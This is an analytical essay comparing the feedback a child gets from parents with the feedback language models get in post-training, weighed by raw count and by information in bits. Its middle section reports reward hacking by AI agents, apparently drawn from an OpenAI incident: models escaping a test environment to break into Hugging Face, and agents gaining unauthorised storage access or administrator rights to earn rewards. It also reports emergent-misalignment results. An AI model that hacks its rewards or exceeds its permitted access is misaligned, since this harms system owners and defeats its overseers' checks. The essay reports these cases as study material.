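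None of the rewards in R1-Zero or the two smaller runs concerned conduct towards others. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on checked or graded tasks as a standard stage of post-training. The five sets of tasks it tests are all about work: software engineering, instructions with many constraints, tool use, professional charts and business documents.

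R1 received some feedback about conduct late in training. Its second round of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400. If each step still had 512 attempts, at most 204,800 of the round's 870,400 attempts received such a reward. DeepSeek limited these rewards because the model might learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses with longer training. The limit can't have been due to a shortage of labels, because DeepSeek could get more judgements about harm at almost no cost.

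The closest thing a child has to a verifiable reward is a physical result, such as a block falling off a tower or a shape not fitting a hole. The child's totals leave out these results because they include only what people do and say. A comparison that includes the model's automatic checks must also include the child's trial and error, a great deal of which is unrecorded. To match R1-Zero over 20,800 waking hours, a child would need 256 such results an hour, or one every 14 seconds. A busy two-year-old might manage that while playing, but hardly all day.

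### Do machine labels add guidance?

Developers can increase a machine-made total without making any new judgement. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA sorted risky prompts by the kind of response each called for, such as a helpline number, a brief refusal or an answer to the innocent part of the request. A model then wrote answers to fit. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reused the resulting 45,000 examples and added machine translations in six languages, which brought the set to about 135,000. About two-thirds of the larger set is therefore translations of examples it already contained. All of these examples are demonstrations, so they don't belong in a count of feedback events.

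Machine labels can be redundant in a less visible way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, treats the labelling model as a stand-in for human judgement and asks how its bias affects what the learner picks up. If a labeller is biased, asking it more often doesn't help. Suppose that the errors in any two labels have a correlation of $\rho$. For settling one general question, such as how bad it is to dodge a question, $n$ labels are then worth only

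$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, the 182,831 comparisons in *Constitutional AI* would be worth about 100, and a million comparisons would be worth about 100 as well. The correlation is invented, and the formula applies only when every label bears on the same question. Labels about different situations can still teach the model how a principle applies to each of them. But where the labeller has a blind spot, no number of its labels will correct it.

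People who label data also share errors. About 20 crowdworkers produced most of Anthropic's early comparisons, and their common preference for safe-sounding answers made the model evasive. A child has even fewer judges. She may hear several hundred thousand approving and correcting remarks, but most come from two or three adults whose opinions stay much the same. Her mother also applies a limited number of household rules repeatedly, yet we would still count fifty corrections about crayons as more than one piece of feedback. If we discount machine labels because they repeat a few principles and share a judge's errors, we have to discount the child's total for the same reasons.

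There is also good evidence that the 16 principles in *Constitutional AI* were not the main source of guidance. A model can apply a principle such as "Choose what a wise person would say" only if it has already learned what wise people say. Larger models were better at identifying the harmful answer, especially when they reasoned in writing first, which suggests that much of the relevant knowledge came from pretraining. Using more principles made the rewritten answers more varied but didn't raise their harmlessness scores.

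Lee and colleagues found something similar without a larger labeller. In one experiment on helpful conversation, the labeller and the learner started as the same model. The labeller rated answers from 1 to 10, and the learner trained directly on those ratings. People preferred the trained model to the original 66% of the time, although no better-informed judge had supplied feedback. The most natural explanation is that the model could already recognise a better answer more reliably than it could write one, and training narrowed the difference. Similarly, a four-year-old may be able to explain why hitting is wrong and still hit her brother.

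On this view, machine labels mostly train a model to use what it already knows more consistently. Another result from Lee and colleagues fits this. When they trained a reward model for summaries on human and machine labels together, the final model did no better than with human labels alone (people preferred it to the starting model 71% of the time, against 74% with human labels alone). The machine labels seem to have contained little that the human ones lacked. But this was only one task, and Lee and colleagues suggest that other ways of combining the labels might work.

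Children judge themselves too, so the labels a model gives its own answers correspond to the private pride and guilt that the child's totals leave out. But other people correct a child's private judgement. She may feel fine about taking her brother's toy, but he will object. A model that learns only from its own ratings gets no such correction unless a person looks at the results. In Anthropic's experiments, training for too long made the model harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or led it to assure most of them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". People noticed and rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Those few edits changed more than another 100,000 labels from the same judge would have. Machine labels should be counted, but their number is a poor guide to how much the model learns from them.

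### When abundant reward teaches the wrong lesson

A reward that is easy to produce in large amounts can also teach a model behavior its developer never intended. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a primary cause was that the models were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online.

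When OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved, it found cheating there too. In one example from its technical report, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. Another agent had to give a post a particular timestamp, but its interface couldn't set one. It obtained administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

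OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. It says this reinforcement may have contributed to what the model did later, but the evidence does not establish that it did. The same models had also faced tasks that were probably impossible and worked on them for an unusually long time.

The checks in these examples worked as designed. The library matched and the timestamp was right. DeepSeek used rules for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because a model can learn to exploit a reward model, but a model can also exploit a rule that checks only the result. A parent who praises a tidy bedroom without looking in the wardrobe makes the same mistake, and may teach the child to hide things.

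A large run repeats a fault in its rewards many times. If R1-Zero's checks had rewarded cheating in one of every thousand attempts, they would have done so about 5,300 times, slightly more than the lowest estimate of how often an adult corrects a child for harming someone. The rate is hypothetical, but it shows how a rare fault can add up to a substantial amount of bad moral training. Scale also makes such faults harder to prevent. OpenAI reports that the size of its training runs makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way.

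A reinforcement-learning run can therefore affect a model's conduct even if none of its rewards is about conduct, because each reward for a finished task also reinforces how the model finished it. Most of this reinforcement is harmless, and some is welcome, since users often want a model to find a shortcut. OpenAI says this makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training.

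The bad lessons didn't displace everything else the models had learned. Some of the agents that came across the break-in declined to join, and one called it clearly unethical. OpenAI is responding by expanding its use of graders that assess how a model did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward a model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Such rewards are feedback about conduct, and they could become numerous, but OpenAI has not given a figure.

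### The side-by-side comparison with machine feedback included

The next table uses the same estimates for the child as the comparison with human labels. It lists comparisons and automatic checks on separate rows and again leaves out reward models' scores. DeepSeek-R1's total combines the 66,000 helpfulness pairs with 106,000 answers marked safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. This count is slightly generous because DeepSeek-V3 wrote the answers in the 66,000 pairs.

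| Feedback counted | Child, over four years | One model | Larger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All: remarks against comparisons | 105,000–1.3 million | *Constitutional AI*: 318,000, of which 183,000 by a model | Uncertain |
| All: remarks against comparisons and safety labels | 105,000–1.3 million | DeepSeek-R1: 172,000 | Uncertain, but more likely the child |
| All: remarks against automatic checks | 105,000–1.3 million | DeepSeek-R1-Zero: 5.3 million | Model, by 4 to 51 times |
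| All: remarks against automatic checks | 105,000–1.3 million | Smaller runs of 2026: 471,000 and 640,000 | Uncertain |
| Harm: corrections against comparisons | 5,000–51,000 | *Constitutional AI*: 183,000 | Model, by 4 to 37 times |
| Harm: corrections against safety labels | 5,000–51,000 | DeepSeek-R1: 106,000 | Model, by 2 to 21 times |
| Harm: corrections against automatic checks | 5,000–51,000 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero: none intended | Child |

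Machine labels close the gap in feedback about harm. It would stay closed even if nine in ten of the machine comparisons in *Constitutional AI* had taught the model nothing new, because the remaining 18,000 would still fall within the child's range, even with everything the parent repeats counted in full.

For feedback of all kinds, the result depends on whether automatic checks of answers to mathematics problems count as feedback. R1-Zero received far more feedback than any child gets from adults if they count, and none if they don't. Without these checks, the totals for the other two models fall within the range for children.

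The mix of feedback varies even more than the amount. Harm to others came up in 6.4% of the situations Dahl recorded and was the subject of 57% of the comparisons in *Constitutional AI*. None of R1-Zero's rewards concerned harm to others. In R1's second round of reinforcement learning, at most 24% of the attempts could have earned a reward for harmlessness.

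## How much can one correction or one label teach?

A rater who picks the better of two goldfish poems answers one yes-or-no question. Information theory measures such answers in *bits*. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, and less if one of them was easy to guess. If the probability of "yes" is $p$, the answer carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

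bits. That is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 at 90% and 0.08 at 99%. The totals so far have treated every feedback event as equal. Converting them into bits shows how unequal they are, although a bit measures only how much a learner could find out, not how much she does.

### Comparisons, rankings and rollouts

A comparison carries at most one bit, and usually much less, because raters make mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Suppose that one of the two answers really is better, and that each rater picks it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

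$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.839$$

A label that is correct about 84% of the time carries $1 - H(0.839) \approx 0.36$ bit. A separate group of contractors, who produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, which would give 0.44 bit per label.

The formula assumes independent errors, so labels carry less information than it suggests if the raters share a bias, as Anthropic's early crowdworkers did. For a poem, there may be no right answer, and a label could then carry a full bit of information about one rater's taste but little about anyone else's.

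Labels within one dataset also differ in how much information they carry. Reward models could predict the labels on near-ties in Llama 2's data about 55% of the time. If those labels were right about which answer was better only 55% of the time, each would carry 0.007 bit, and it would take about fifty of them to match one ordinary label.

A full ranking of nine answers also carries at most $\log_2(9!)$, or 18.5 bits. If mistakes remove the same share of information from a ranking as from a comparison, about 6.7 bits remain for a ranking of nine and 1.7 for a ranking of four. InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings would then carry between 55,000 bits, if each covered four answers, and 223,000, if each covered nine. That compares with 59,000 bits for the comparisons behind Anthropic's early assistant and 515,000 for those behind Llama 2.

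Demonstrations carry far more information than comparisons. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues, puts the information in typical training text at around one bit per token. At that rate, a 38-token answer by an OpenAI contractor carries about as much information as a hundred ordinary comparisons. But most of that information concerns the exact wording, which the developer may not care about.

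Thinking Machines argue that in reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail attempt provides at most about one bit of information, however long it is. The common methods make the attempt more or less likely by an amount that depends on the reward. Because the model produced the attempt itself, only the reward provides new information about what the developer wants. A run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each therefore offers at most 320,000 bits, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run offered at most 5.3 million.

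In the article's experiments, the researchers froze a model and trained only a small add-on with about 3 million adjustable numbers. The model learned mathematics as well as it did when they trained all of it. This fits the argument but doesn't establish the figure of one bit, since 3 million numbers can store much more than 320,000 bits. The researchers also caution that the limit may apply only to this family of methods.

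Most rollouts provide less than the maximum amount of information. The 4-billion-parameter model that went from 7% to 50% correct would have received about 0.37 bit per attempt at the start and up to 1 bit at the end. Even 1 bit is a generous estimate, because an average of 50% can include many questions that the model always gets right and many that it always gets wrong.

The philosopher Toby Ord compares this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimates that for most of pretraining, each token of text offers a model about 3 bits of information. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a hard reasoning problem might take 10,000 tokens and a long software task a million, but either provides at most one bit. Reinforcement learning on such long tasks therefore offers something like a millionth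 as much information per token. Ord adds that these figures are upper limits and that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board seldom matters.

### What a parent's correction carries

A parent's remark that only marks an act as good or bad also carries at most one bit, and less if the child can guess which it will be. Hart and Risley's counts allow a rough calculation for their three groups of families.

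| Families | Approving and disapproving remarks per hour | Share approving | Bits per remark, at most | Bits per hour, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 37 | 86% | 0.57 | 21 |
| Working-class | 19 | 63% | 0.95 | 18 |
| On welfare | 16 | 31% | 0.90 | 14 |

Children in professional families heard 2.3 times as many such remarks as children in families on welfare, but by this measure they received only about 1.5 times as much information, because approval was so frequent that they could usually expect it. The calculation leaves out whatever a child learns from her parents' silence. It also assumes that she can't use the situation to predict their reaction, although a girl about to draw on the wallpaper with a crayon probably can.

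Besides marking an act as bad, many corrections identify the act or give a reason. Suppose that a toddler has done eight things in the last few seconds, each equally likely to be the problem. A bare "no" leaves all eight open. "Don't pull the dog's tail" identifies one, which adds $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. A reason such as "it hurts him" is harder to measure in bits, because it also covers things she hasn't tried yet, like pulling the dog's ears.

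*LILO* (2025) describes a program that searches for the option a decision-maker would like best, using the feedback so far to choose what to try next. One statement in ordinary language could help roughly as much as 8 to 16 comparisons, and the advantage was clearest at the start, when the program had the least information. Nobody has shown that this ratio holds for toddlers, but it would matter a good deal if it did, because the mothers Dahl studied gave a reason in 41% of the situations he recorded.

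Repeating a correction makes it less informative. Once a child is 95% sure that drawing on the wall will earn a "no", hearing it again carries only 0.07 bit. Parents keep saying it anyway, presumably because a child who knows a rule doesn't always follow it. Similarly, Ord points out that developers may have to train a model on tasks it can already do to push its reliability above 99%, even though each success is then hardly a surprise. For both learners, repeated feedback may build a habit while conveying almost no information.

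### Working out what the judgement was about

Credit assignment is a problem for models as well as children. A poem about a goldfish may have good rhymes and a dreadful last line, but the reward model gives it one score. In the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, every token in an attempt gets the same credit or blame, including tokens that did not affect the result.

A model can learn which features of its answers affect the reward by attempting the same question many times, for example sixteen. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* why this works. Features that affect the reward appear more often in successful attempts, so their effects on training add up, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. The method fails when two features always occur together. If every attempt that passes the test also cheats, averaging over more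 attempts will not separate passing from cheating.

A child seldom gets sixteen tries at the same situation, but she has the advantage of timing. The mothers in Dahl's study usually stepped in while the child was still reaching or climbing, so "no" could refer to only a few things. They could also point, or lift her hand off the cat. When the reply is vague and noisy, such as "what?" after an ungrammatical sentence, a child without these aids could need over a hundred repetitions to learn as much about a single sentence.

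Researchers have begun to give models corrections that identify the mistake. In a small example from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), a model had to write a program that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback on its answer was "Don't include n." The researchers then had the model reconsider its answer, token by token, with the feedback in view. The probability it gave to the faulty part of the code dropped, while its probabilities for most of the rest stayed about the same.

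Their training method uses those changes as its signal. For a possible token $\hat{y}_t$ at position $t$ of an attempt, given the question $x$, the feedback $f$ and the attempt so far $y_{<t}$, the push is

$$A_t(\hat{y}_t) = \log\frac{\pi(\hat{y}_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(\hat{y}_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns. A token that looks worse in hindsight gets a negative push, and a token that the feedback doesn't affect gets none. On competitive programming problems, where the feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, the method reached 48.8% accuracy, against 41.2% for an improved version of the usual method. It matched the usual method's final score with a quarter of the attempts.

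Larger models gained more, which Hübotter and colleagues attribute to larger models being better at using information in a prompt. So learners get more from an explanation if they can already follow it. This is probably true of children too, which is a reason not to give full credit for every explanation a mother gives a 14-month-old.

Following a correction is also different from learning from it. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a judge criticise a model's first answer and let the model try again. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the second answers but hardly improved the first ones. The model had learned to use criticism when it got some, much as a child can put her shoes away every time she is told and never otherwise. Song and colleagues got better first answers by training the model either to give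 its corrected answer on the first try, without the criticism, or to predict the criticism.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The value of a label also depends on which two answers the rater sees. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Asghari, Chute and colleagues, gives an example in which a model had to say whether a comment about water-rich vegetables was positive or negative. A rater's choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." shows almost nothing, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" settles what the right answer was.

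To find useful pairs automatically, the researchers gave their reward model 100 small add-ons that each estimated raters' preferences slightly differently. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 answers, and the program picked the pair on which the 100 estimates differed most. The researchers updated both models after each batch of 64 choices, before starting the next. For the baseline, which they call offline RLHF, they collected all the comparisons on answers from the original model before training.

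The new method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the baseline at 200,000, a measured tenfold gain. Better choice of pairs accounts for only part of the gain, because updating the models continuously also helped a great deal by itself. Parents also respond continuously, reacting to what a child does now rather than to things she did last year.

The researchers also project that a million comparisons would match a billion collected offline, a gain of 1,000 times. They got that figure by fitting a curve to each method's results and extending it. The projection may turn out to be right, but they had 200,000 prompts for training, so the baseline's curve has to extend to 5,000 times the largest amount of data they tried.

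Even for the measured result, a reward model built from Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the human raters' choices. The same model then judged which method had won, so a method that learned the model's quirks would have looked better than it was. Real raters also get tired and differ from one another. A tenfold gain under these conditions doesn't show that Meta could have trained Llama 2 with 142,000 comparisons, especially as Meta was already collecting new ones every week on recent versions of the model. The result still shows that two datasets of the same size can differ in value by a factor of about ten, which is more than the gap between children and models in several rows of the comparison.

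### When a few examples are enough

The best-known case for small datasets is LIMA, a 2023 experiment whose name stands for "less is more for alignment". Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, and it became good at following instructions. They concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style to use with people, a claim known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. The 2026 textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* compares such a model to a student who doesn't realise they know the answer until they see a few good examples.

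Later work supports part of this. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how long a program has to be to get a given score from a model, including any data or settings stored in it. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. That is about 1.2 million bits, roughly twice what Llama 2's comparisons carry in total at 0.36 bit each.

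But they also found that a freshly pretrained model needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best scores, while a post-trained one needed far shorter programs. They cite critics, including Lambert, who showed that on many tasks a model keeps improving until it has had a lot of post-training. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that shallow changes were enough to make answers safe and inoffensive but fell short on tasks that need more knowledge. The safety result is more relevant to a comparison with moral upbringing. It suggests that a model that already has the relevant knowledge can learn good manners with little training, though an inoffensive answer is weak evidence of good values.

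In the most extreme result, Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, adjusting only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Training made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits of information, but the change that training stored fits in 208 bits. With demonstrations instead of rewards, training the same 13 numbers raised accuracy only to 83%. The researchers' explanation is that a demonstration mixes relevant and irrelevant information, and a model must store both, whereas a reward carries little information but all of it is relevant.

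Part of the original 15-point gain may have come from learning to present answers in the expected form rather than from better mathematics, because the same model scored 88.2% on these problems before any training in another of the researchers' set-ups. The researchers also note that models in this family may have met similar problems in pretraining. The training seems to have brought out an ability the model mostly had already. Picking one pattern of behaviour out of a thousand that a model already has takes only about 10 bits, while building the pattern from nothing could take millions.

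A small set of examples can also make a model worse. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. None of the examples mentioned ethics. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

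The number of examples doesn't explain this, because what the model learned depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the assistant's code was just as insecure, but the trained model didn't turn hostile. Similarly, a father who tells his daughter to say she is four so she can ride the bus free may be teaching her about bus fares or about lying, and a count would record one demonstration in either case.

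A low total should therefore do less to reassure people who think models get too much guidance, or to worry people who think they get too little. InstructGPT was trained on 12,725 demonstrations, twice as many as it took to make GPT-4o hostile. If Byrnes is right that evolution supplied most of the drives behind children's behaviour, a correction may also work by selecting among dispositions the child already has.

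### The comparison in units of information

The table below uses one ordinary comparison, about 0.36 bit, as its unit. A parent's bare "no" or "well done" counts as one unit. A ranking of four answers counts as 4.6 units, and a ranking of nine counts as 18.5. A pass-or-fail rollout counts as up to 2.8 units, because an automatic check makes fewer mistakes than a rater.

The range for the child depends on how much a reason adds to a correction, and the low end assumes it adds nothing. For the high end, an explained correction counts as 16 comparisons, as in *LILO*, and mothers explain themselves in 41% of discipline encounters. Counting reasons this way raises the highest total for all feedback from 1.3 million to 2.6 million, and the highest total for feedback about harm from 51,000 to 156,000.

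| Feedback | Child, in units | Model, in units | Larger side by raw count | Larger side by information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All: InstructGPT | 105,000–2.6 million | 152,000–613,000 | Child | Uncertain |
| All: Anthropic's early assistant | 105,000–2.6 million | 162,000 | Uncertain, but more likely the child | Uncertain, but more likely the child |
| All: Llama 2 | 105,000–2.6 million | 1.42 million | Model | Uncertain, but more likely the model |
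| All: DeepSeek-R1-Zero, automatic checks | 105,000–2.6 million | Up to 15 million | Model | Model, in all but extreme cases |
| Harm: InstructGPT | 5,000–156,000 | At most 11,000–42,000 | Child | Uncertain |
| Harm: Anthropic's early assistant | 5,000–156,000 | 44,000 | Uncertain, but more likely the model | Uncertain |
| Harm: Llama 2 | 5,000–156,000 | 100,000–142,000 | Model | Uncertain, but more likely the model |
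| Harm: *Constitutional AI*, machine labels | 5,000–156,000 | 183,000 | Model | Model, if machine labels count in full |
| Human feedback only: Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 | 105,000–2.6 million | Probably few or none | Child | Child |

The child's lead over InstructGPT, which was the most secure result in the comparison with human labels, doesn't hold. It depended on counting one discipline encounter as equal to one ranking, but a ranking of nine answers can hold much more information than two or three rounds of "no".

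R1-Zero still has a larger total than the child. Its total would fall below the child's highest only if its rollouts averaged less than about 0.18 bit each, which would mean that the model typically got a question right less than 3% or more than 97% of the time. The child also still receives more human feedback than Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, because they used so few human labels that no weighting could make the total large. The result for *Constitutional AI* holds only as a raw count, because its 183,000 labels come from one judge and share that judge's mistakes.

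For Llama 2, the answer depends on how much more a small child learns from a correction when it comes with a reason. Finding out would require a study comparing how children's behaviour changes after an explained correction and after a bare "no", with the number of corrections held equal.

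## What does a count of feedback leave out?

The totals so far, even when weighted for information, include only what adults say and do in response to a child. Steven Byrnes thinks most of what trains a child comes from other sources. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he agrees that people learn through reinforcement, but argues that a child's rewards come from a function her genes built into her brain. Her parents can arrange events that may or may not trigger it.

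### Rewards from inside the child

Byrnes compares two rewards for a defiant child. One is the pleasure she takes in thinking defiant thoughts, which comes at exactly the moment of the thought and is always rewarding, because the pleasure is the reward. The other is her parents' praise when she behaves. They can't see her thoughts, so they may praise her just after she has got away with something bad. She may not enjoy the praise, and may even dislike it. Byrnes supposes that the inner reward might come 3,000 times a day and the praise only a few times.

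Those numbers are illustrations, and the second is too low for a small child. At Hart and Risley's rates, a child in a professional family would hear about 460 affirmations a day, and a child in a family on welfare about 70. The four-year range for all approving and correcting remarks is 105,000 to 1.3 million, or 72 to 890 a day. If Byrnes's 3,000 is roughly right, inner rewards outnumber the adults' remarks by between 3 and 42 to one, rather than the roughly thousand to one his own figures imply.

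Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on the ratio, though. A child who spends time with her parents learns whatever best satisfies her own reward function in their presence, and this can differ a lot from what they want her to learn. He has compared parents to people hired to play Go against a program that learns only from winning and losing. The players would affect the program, but mostly it would learn to exploit their mistakes. If they wanted it to play conservatively, they could only lose on purpose whenever it played that way, whereas a rater in RLHF can pick the more conservative of two games.

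Pope and Belrose accept part of this, noting that children often rebel by doing the opposite of what they are told. They conclude that AI should be easier to control than children are, because with AI "we are the innate reward system". Byrnes writes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that he isn't sure what this means, even for language models. Belrose has answered that it means developers update the model's circuitry directly. On that reading, a preference label is more like a child's pang of guilt than her father's telling-off, because training applies it whatever the model was inclined to do before.

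A label reliably changes the model, but it can change the wrong thing, so Byrnes's complaint about praise applies to models too. A rater sees the finished answer and not how the model arrived at it. The OpenAI agent that copied a software library instead of recreating it was rewarded in the same way as a child who is praised because nobody caught her cheating.

Byrnes also objects that the reward in RLHF approximates adults' preferences, not their inborn drives. He thinks the inborn drive behind laughter, for example, involves hormone levels and signalling pathways in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, whereas a rater choosing between two jokes uses an adult sense of humour. He guesses that the drives behind compassion would fill hundreds of lines of code, and says that nobody knows what those lines are. Developers can reward compassionate answers without knowing them, but the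 model then learns from the judgements of people who have compassion, and we can't tell from the number of labels whether it acquires anything like the drive.

One reply in defense of parents is that they control many of the things a child finds rewarding, such as dessert, company and a turn on the swings, even though they can't change what she finds rewarding. One reader of Byrnes's essay added that early experience affects which rewards a child ever comes across, and that finding the others could take more than a lifetime. Byrnes thinks crediting parents for kind adults is almost as absurd as crediting them for adults with four-chambered hearts. But he allows for some lasting effects, including regional accents and certain phobias, and he accepts that parents can ruin a child through starvation, isolation or lead poisoning.

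Praise may also get its force from an inborn drive for approval. Byrnes has since proposed that most people have such a drive, and that it rewards them when someone they admire thinks well of them, or when they only imagine it. If he is right, one remark from a mother can lead to many private rewards later that the totals don't include.

If the count is meant to measure how strongly other people's judgements shape the learner, the totals understate the model's feedback relative to the child's, because every label takes effect and many remarks don't. If it is meant to measure all the reward a learner receives, the totals overstate the model's feedback relative to the child's, because they leave out the child's inner rewards. At 3,000 inner rewards a day, a child would have 4.4 million in four years, three times the number of comparisons used to train Llama 2.

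### Falls, examples and other children

Children also get feedback from bumps and falls. Noel, Chambers and colleagues (2018), in *Boo-boos as the building blocks of pain expression*, counted the bumps and scrapes of 52 Canadian children aged 12 to 32 months. Each child came with a parent to one of three two-hour parties at an indoor play centre with a climbing wall, a rope ladder and a spiral slide. Observers logged every knock that upset the child or that they thought they would have found painful themselves, at least briefly. They recorded 101 in 99.5 hours, or 1.02 per child per hour.

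The child or an object caused 92% of these incidents, for example when she fell while running or tripped on a ladder. Parents didn't notice 16% of the incidents and saw another 25% but didn't react. When they did react, they mostly asked if the child was all right, said "oops", stayed closer or picked her up. They told a child to be more careful after only 4% of the incidents, and nobody scolded. So about two-fifths of the time the knock was the only feedback, and in most other cases the parent comforted the child without judging what she had done.

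At that rate, a child would have 21,000 bumps and scrapes in four years. Earlier studies of children aged three to seven found 0.34 to 0.41 an hour, and using those rates from the third birthday lowers the total to between 14,000 and 15,000. This is probably still too high, because few homes have a climbing wall. The lower total is close to the top of the range for discipline encounters about harming someone, but no more than 14% of the lowest total for approving and correcting remarks. The mothers Dahl observed stepped in for the child's own safety 3.9 times an hour, so if the two samples are at all alike, mothers step in about four times for every bump a toddler has.

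Painful results are a small part of what a child learns from objects, since most failed attempts don't hurt. Pain from objects also teaches her more about those objects than about people. When she hits her brother, he cries, hits back or stops playing with her. Dahl's count omits these reactions because it includes only what mothers did, yet they are feedback on the kind of conduct that a comparison with moral training is about.

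Children also learn by watching. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), people tend to identify, adopt and enforce the norms of their community from an early age. These include unwritten rules, such as how close to stand to someone while talking. A child could hardly learn every such rule from a separate correction. And if children enforce norms, they also correct one another, and none of the home studies counted those corrections.

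In the Inuit, Aka and Sinhala families that Dahl mentions, adults rarely corrected small children, which suggests that children can learn much from example. The children may still have received feedback, though, because a frown, a silence or a change of subject can express disapproval, and an observer looking for explicit correction might not record it. The Tseltal infants are better evidence for learning without instruction, because researchers tested what they had learned. But the infants were tested on understanding words that people rarely said to them, which is different from learning not to bite.

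A model's nearest equivalent to watching other people is its pretraining text, which contains far more arguments, apologies and reprimands than a child could witness. Byrnes points out that a child copies people because she wants to, so she can be selective about whom she copies. A freshly pretrained model has no such desire and outputs whatever it predicts will come next. It can continue a bully's speech as readily as a kind person's, so post-training has to make one more likely than the other.

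Counting consequences therefore makes the model's feedback look scarcer, particularly in its dealings with people, because nobody cries when it writes something cruel during training. Counting examples makes its guidance look more plentiful, although nothing indicates which examples to follow.

### Explanations, force and trust

Hoffman argued that children learn to care about others mainly when parents explain how the child's actions have hurt someone, a method he called *induction*. A parent might tell a girl, "He's crying because you took his truck," which directs her attention to her brother. She feels sorry for him, realises that she is the cause and feels guilty, and remembering this can restrain her next time. Hoffman thought a parent has to apply enough pressure to make the child listen, but that too much makes her frightened or angry, so she thinks about herself instead of her brother.

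Julia Krevans and John Gibbs tested Hoffman's theory in 1996 with 78 pupils in early adolescence. As the theory predicts, pupils whose parents relied more on induction tended to be more empathic, and the more empathic pupils tended to be kinder and more helpful. But the study was correlational, and parents may find it easier to reason with an empathic child. The sample was also small enough that a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.08 to 0.49, so the true relationship could be negligible or strong.

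*Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) draws on stronger evidence from three studies of about 100 families each, which followed children over time and together covered the first six years of life. To measure guilt, an experimenter showed the child an object that the researchers had rigged to fall apart when she handled it, told her it was special and asked her to promise to be careful. After it broke, the experimenter expressed mild regret and waited for a minute while the researchers recorded whether the child looked away, tensed up, confessed or apologised. Later the experimenter brought back an intact copy and reassured her.

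The researchers measured conduct by leaving children alone with attractive toys they had been told not to touch, or with a dull chore such as tidying up. In another test, the child could win prizes in a game only by breaking its rules, and they timed how long she kept to the rules.

Children whose mothers relied on *power assertion*, or forceful control, showed less distress after breaking the object, even after the researchers allowed for how much guilt the child had shown earlier. These children were also worse at keeping rules when alone, even after the researchers allowed for traits such as defiance, which might provoke a mother into using force. Children showed more guilt at preschool age if they and their mothers had been warm and responsive to each other in the first two years. A good relationship in early childhood also predicted better conduct later.

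The best approach seemed to depend on the child. Gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience mainly in fearful children. For fearless ones, a secure attachment to the mother and her responsiveness were better predictors. Kochanska and Aksan suggest that gentle discipline makes a fearful child just uneasy enough to take in the message but hardly affects a fearless one, who may cooperate because she enjoys the relationship. Nobody assigned families to a style of discipline at random, so other differences between families could explain part of these results. For example, a mother and child may both behave well because they share genes for an even temper.

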